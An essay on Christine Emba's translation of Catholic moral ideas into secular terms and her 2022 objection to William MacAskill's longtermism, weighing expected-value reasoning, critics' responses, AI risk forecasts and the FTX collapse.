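Emba grew up evangelical and became a Catholic in her last year at Princeton. She told the National Catholic Register that her faith is "a backdrop to how I think through certain questions", sometimes without her noticing. She said, "I didn't write this book for my priest," and she calls her method "translation", by which she means putting moral claims into terms that people with other beliefs can follow.

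Most of her essays make arguments that don't depend on her faith. An atheist can accept that young men need role models or that habits shape desire. She often argues this way even in religious company. In May 2023 the Catholic Information Center in Washington co-hosted a discussion of Mary Harrington's book *Feminism against Progress*, and Emba (2023) opened her response by asking what people mean by "feminist" and "progress", and how they came to see the two as opposed.

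Emba openly starts from religion when she discusses the purpose of sex. When Billingham asked what sex is for, she first mentioned that she is Catholic, then answered that it is meant to unite two people and is often procreative. Those are the two purposes the Church teaches. A secular reader can agree that sex often brings people together, but "meant to" implies a design. With Moore, who shares her belief in the soul, she combined secular and religious reasons, saying that neither our brains nor our souls are wired to keep pornography apart from the rest of life.

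Some religious readers think her secular version of Aquinas leaves out too much. The National Catholic Register's interviewer admired her method but pointed out that Aquinas based his idea of what is good for people on an account of human nature, while Emba relies on empathy. Considering a partner's feelings won't secure that person's good if the feelings are mistaken. Blake was harsher, calling her position "moralist therapeutic Thomism" that asks people to be kinder but gives them few rules.

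They are right that she leaves the good largely undefined. But she can't adopt the Church's rules without losing the readers she is writing for, and she may not accept them all herself. In *Rethinking Sex* she writes that neither "total abstinence" nor "assimilation to mainstream sexual culture" suited her sense of who she was.

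## Why did she object to longtermism, and how strong is the objection?

A few months after publishing *Rethinking Sex*, which is about what two people owe each other, Emba wrote about what people owe to strangers who may live centuries from now. She was responding to *What We Owe the Future*, which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published in August 2022. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week, according to Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism. An admirer's tally, *Will MacAskill Media for WWOTF*, had counted 16 podcasts and 18 articles by about the start of September. Emba, then a columnist at the Post, criticized longtermism in a column apparently headed "Why 'longtermism' isn't ethically sound".

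### The idea and the column

MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The philosopher Peter Singer inspired the movement with his argument that people should give to the poor what they now spend on luxuries. Many effective altruists later turned to longtermism, the view that the distant future is a key moral priority today. In practice, they worry mainly about existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

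MacAskill's case has three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the long-term future is the most important moral priority of our time. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended that view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argued that effects on the far future largely determine which options are best when a society or an individual donor decides which causes to fund, and when anyone chooses a career.

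Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, quotes two passages from Emba's column that outline her objection. She grants that longtermism is "compelling at first blush" but finds that "as a value system, its practical implications are worrisome". She worries that it means treating "preventing existential threats to humanity as the most valuable philanthropic cause". She doesn't mention AI or accuse longtermists of overconfidence about prediction in either passage. The rest of the article, including its examples, is Kaspersen and Wallach's own argument.

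### How large numbers win

Suppose a charity can make only one grant. It can help a billion people today for certain, or it can take a 1 percent chance of helping a trillion future people by the same amount each. To find the expected value of the gamble, multiply the number of people by the chance of success:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000,000,000

The gamble helps ten billion people in expectation, ten times as many as the certain grant, although it has a 99% chance of helping nobody. Its expected value remains higher than the grant's until its chance of success falls to one in a thousand. If the future could hold a thousand trillion people, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to match the grant.

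The blogger Matthew Yglesias took this reasoning to an extreme in a Slow Boring post, *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, which Ball (2022) quotes in *More Longtermism*. Yglesias imagines a 0.001 percent chance that climate change will wipe out humanity, and a way to cut it to 0.0001 percent by killing half of everyone alive. Among today's eight billion people, the cut would save about 72,000 lives on average, while the killing would take four billion. But if the future holds more than about 440 trillion people, the plan would save more lives on average than it took.

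MacAskill does not endorse this, and one of his rules for acting under uncertainty is to avoid causing harm. Emba's worry is also about philanthropy, where donors choose whom to help and don't have to kill anyone. But a donor who follows the same arithmetic will leave sick people untreated whenever the numbers favoring another cause are large enough.

### The premise she has to reject

Emba can't easily deny that future people count, because then it would be fine to bury poison that will leak in 200 years. She could doubt that there will be very many of them, but nobody can rule out a huge future population, and even a modest chance of one keeps the expected number high.

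It is easier for her to dispute whether we can help future people. The 1 percent in the example is made up. If the true chance is 0.01 percent, the expected number helped drops to 100 million, so the option that is certain to help a billion people is much better. Longtermists reply that some events have lasting effects that are easier to predict, and that extinction is one of them because it is permanent. That is true, but a donor still needs to know how much a particular grant reduces the chance of extinction.

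Another way to resist the argument is to say that preventing extinction mostly brings people into existence, which isn't the same as helping someone who exists or will exist anyway. In a passage Future Matters quotes, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that even someone who finds this distinction plausible might be wrong about it, and should therefore give possible lives some value. In the example, the gamble and the certain grant are equally good if each possible life counts for a tenth as much as an existing one, and the gamble is better if it counts for more.

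Emba could accept all three of MacAskill's premises in some form and still reject the conclusion that worries her, because it depends on a fourth premise, that we should add up benefits across everyone, multiply by the probabilities and choose the largest total. Read's *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* finds this premise in MacAskill's remark that "more of a good thing is better". Rejecting it would fit Emba's sexual ethic, which starts with the good of the particular person in front of you.

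But charity for people alive today also mostly helps strangers. Someone who pays for mosquito nets in Malawi never learns which children would have died without them. So concern for the particular person can't by itself explain why a stranger today should come before a stranger in the year 2300. A stronger basis for Emba's objection is that a sick child already exists and has a claim to help, which shouldn't automatically lose to a small chance of a very large benefit.

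She would have to put this carefully, because a rule that ignored all small chances would be foolish. Future Matters summarises Gregory Lewis's list of risks that society sensibly takes seriously even when they are as small as one in a million, including some in aviation safety and asteroid defence. Caring about the distant future also doesn't require counting up everyone who might live then. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that people owe something to their successors because they themselves benefited from the work and sacrifices of earlier generations. Emba's objection doesn't conflict with such a duty, which could exist alongside duties to the poor and the sick.

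### Did she attack the wrong claim?

*What We Owe the Future* calls the long-term future "a" key priority, which leaves room for others. The phrase "the most valuable philanthropic cause" is much closer to strong longtermism. A defender of the book can fairly complain that Emba objected to a ranking it doesn't require. Kaspersen and Wallach make the same slip when they describe MacAskill's core idea as making humanity's fate the "top moral priority".

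Emba has a decent excuse, since MacAskill had argued for the stronger view only a year earlier. Read notes that MacAskill still calls himself "sympathetic" to that view, and suspects that MacAskill defended the weaker one for marketing reasons. Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) makes the same charge at length. It reports that the movement's early members had, by MacAskill's account, begun to see the importance of good marketing before they voted for the name "Effective Altruism" over options such as "Effective Utilitarian Community".

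People can sincerely believe the ideas they market, though. In a reply posted under blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Long termism vs existential risk*, one defender of both labels wanted to promote "a diversity of memes that we believe" and see which caught on. MacAskill's reasons for choosing the weaker thesis also have no bearing on whether it is true.

The philosopher Michael Plant makes a more useful complaint. According to The Ethical Economist, a blog that defends longtermism against him, he found the book ambiguous about how much money and effort should go to the long term. This ambiguity matters more to Emba's objection than the choice between "a" and "the". Ord has proposed that humanity start by spending more on protecting its future than it spends on ice cream, which hardly anyone would find worrisome. Emba is right to worry if longtermism requires most of what people now give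 to the poor, but the word "key" leaves the amount unclear.

Spending data from 2022 partly supported her critics. In a Vox article summarised in *Will MacAskill Media for WWOTF*, Kelsey Piper used data from the charity evaluator GiveWell to argue that effective altruism was "growing on all fronts". Donations to help poor people were evidently not falling, though their share of the total could have been. Some projects also help both poor people and future generations. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, would be useful in an ordinary epidemic as well as in one that threatened everybody.

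### Saving people who are already alive

Yglesias mainly argues that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". Extinction in the near term would kill the eight billion people alive now, so cutting the risk of it by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* adds that worry about oneself, one's children and any nieces and nephews should already motivate much of the work. According to van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary in *Future Matters Reader*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly think longtermists should ask governments to adopt policies against catastrophe that pass a standard cost-benefit test, without appealing to the overwhelming importance of the future.

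This is a good reason to spend money on existential risk, but it doesn't show that existential risk is the *most* valuable cause. Future Matters reports rough estimates by the forecaster Eli Lifland that count only benefits to people alive today. By those estimates, work on existential risk was not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary global health programmes. Lifland concluded that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people. Anyone who defends the work purely for the sake of people alive today may therefore have to give up the claim Emba objected to, that it should come first.

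AI strengthens the case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people alive today, because the danger may be close. As early as September 2022, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI taking control by 2100 at 25 percent, according to Future Matters, one of whose editors belongs to the group. Many of today's schoolchildren will still be alive then. If the forecast is roughly right, Emba can support work on AI risk out of concern for people she could meet, and much of the conflict between helping present and future people disappears.

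Future people still affect how much caution is justified. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths. If only people now alive count, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point. If a trillion future people count equally, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. In this case a longtermist would be more cautious, and ignoring the far future would make it easier to justify taking risks with everybody now alive.

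People can also use the future to justify haste. In remarks for the Oxford Union in March 2026, the philosopher Crary (2026) attacked champions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental work. She said some of them think it important enough to warrant "measures causing mass near-term suffering and death". This is a harsher version of Emba's worry, and arguing that the danger is near doesn't answer it, because the promised benefits still lie in the future. But the mistake is to count the future's benefits and leave out its risks. In an interview quoted in the Carnegie Council article, MacAskill himself suggested that the world might want to regulate or slow down certain areas of AI.

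### Who answered her

Few people seem to have responded directly to Emba's column. Kaspersen and Wallach, who run a project on AI and equality, agreed with it in late September 2022. They expanded on the point about trade-offs, asking who should make sacrifices for speculative threats and who gets to decide. They noted that money spent preparing for future pandemics can't also treat today's diseases.

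They also imagined governments devoting a quarter of humanity's resources to stopping asteroids. This is a poor test of longtermism because, after the first telescopes and deflection missions, more money would reduce the risk very little, so a longtermist would spend it elsewhere.

Kaspersen and Wallach's own main argument is that longtermism could become a "Trojan horse" for vested interests. A billionaire whose technology does harm now might fund thinkers who worry about extinction, to draw public and government attention away from regulating it. They say that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their money from the same billionaires who are building it. This is a fair reason to look closely at who funds research, but a risk can be real even if the people funding its study have something to gain.

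The money soon became an embarrassment for a different reason, the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. In October 2022 MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded FTX to earn money for the movement's causes, planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. FTX declared bankruptcy in mid-November. Crary's earlier article *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reported that FTX's charitable Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed $14 million to his main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised.

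FTX's collapse gives some support to doubts about prediction, because people who specialised in foreseeing remote catastrophes had failed to foresee one at a major donor's company. It has no bearing on whether future people count. Emba was well placed to make the point about prediction, having criticised the movement about two months earlier, but she doesn't seem to have written about FTX, or about longtermism again.
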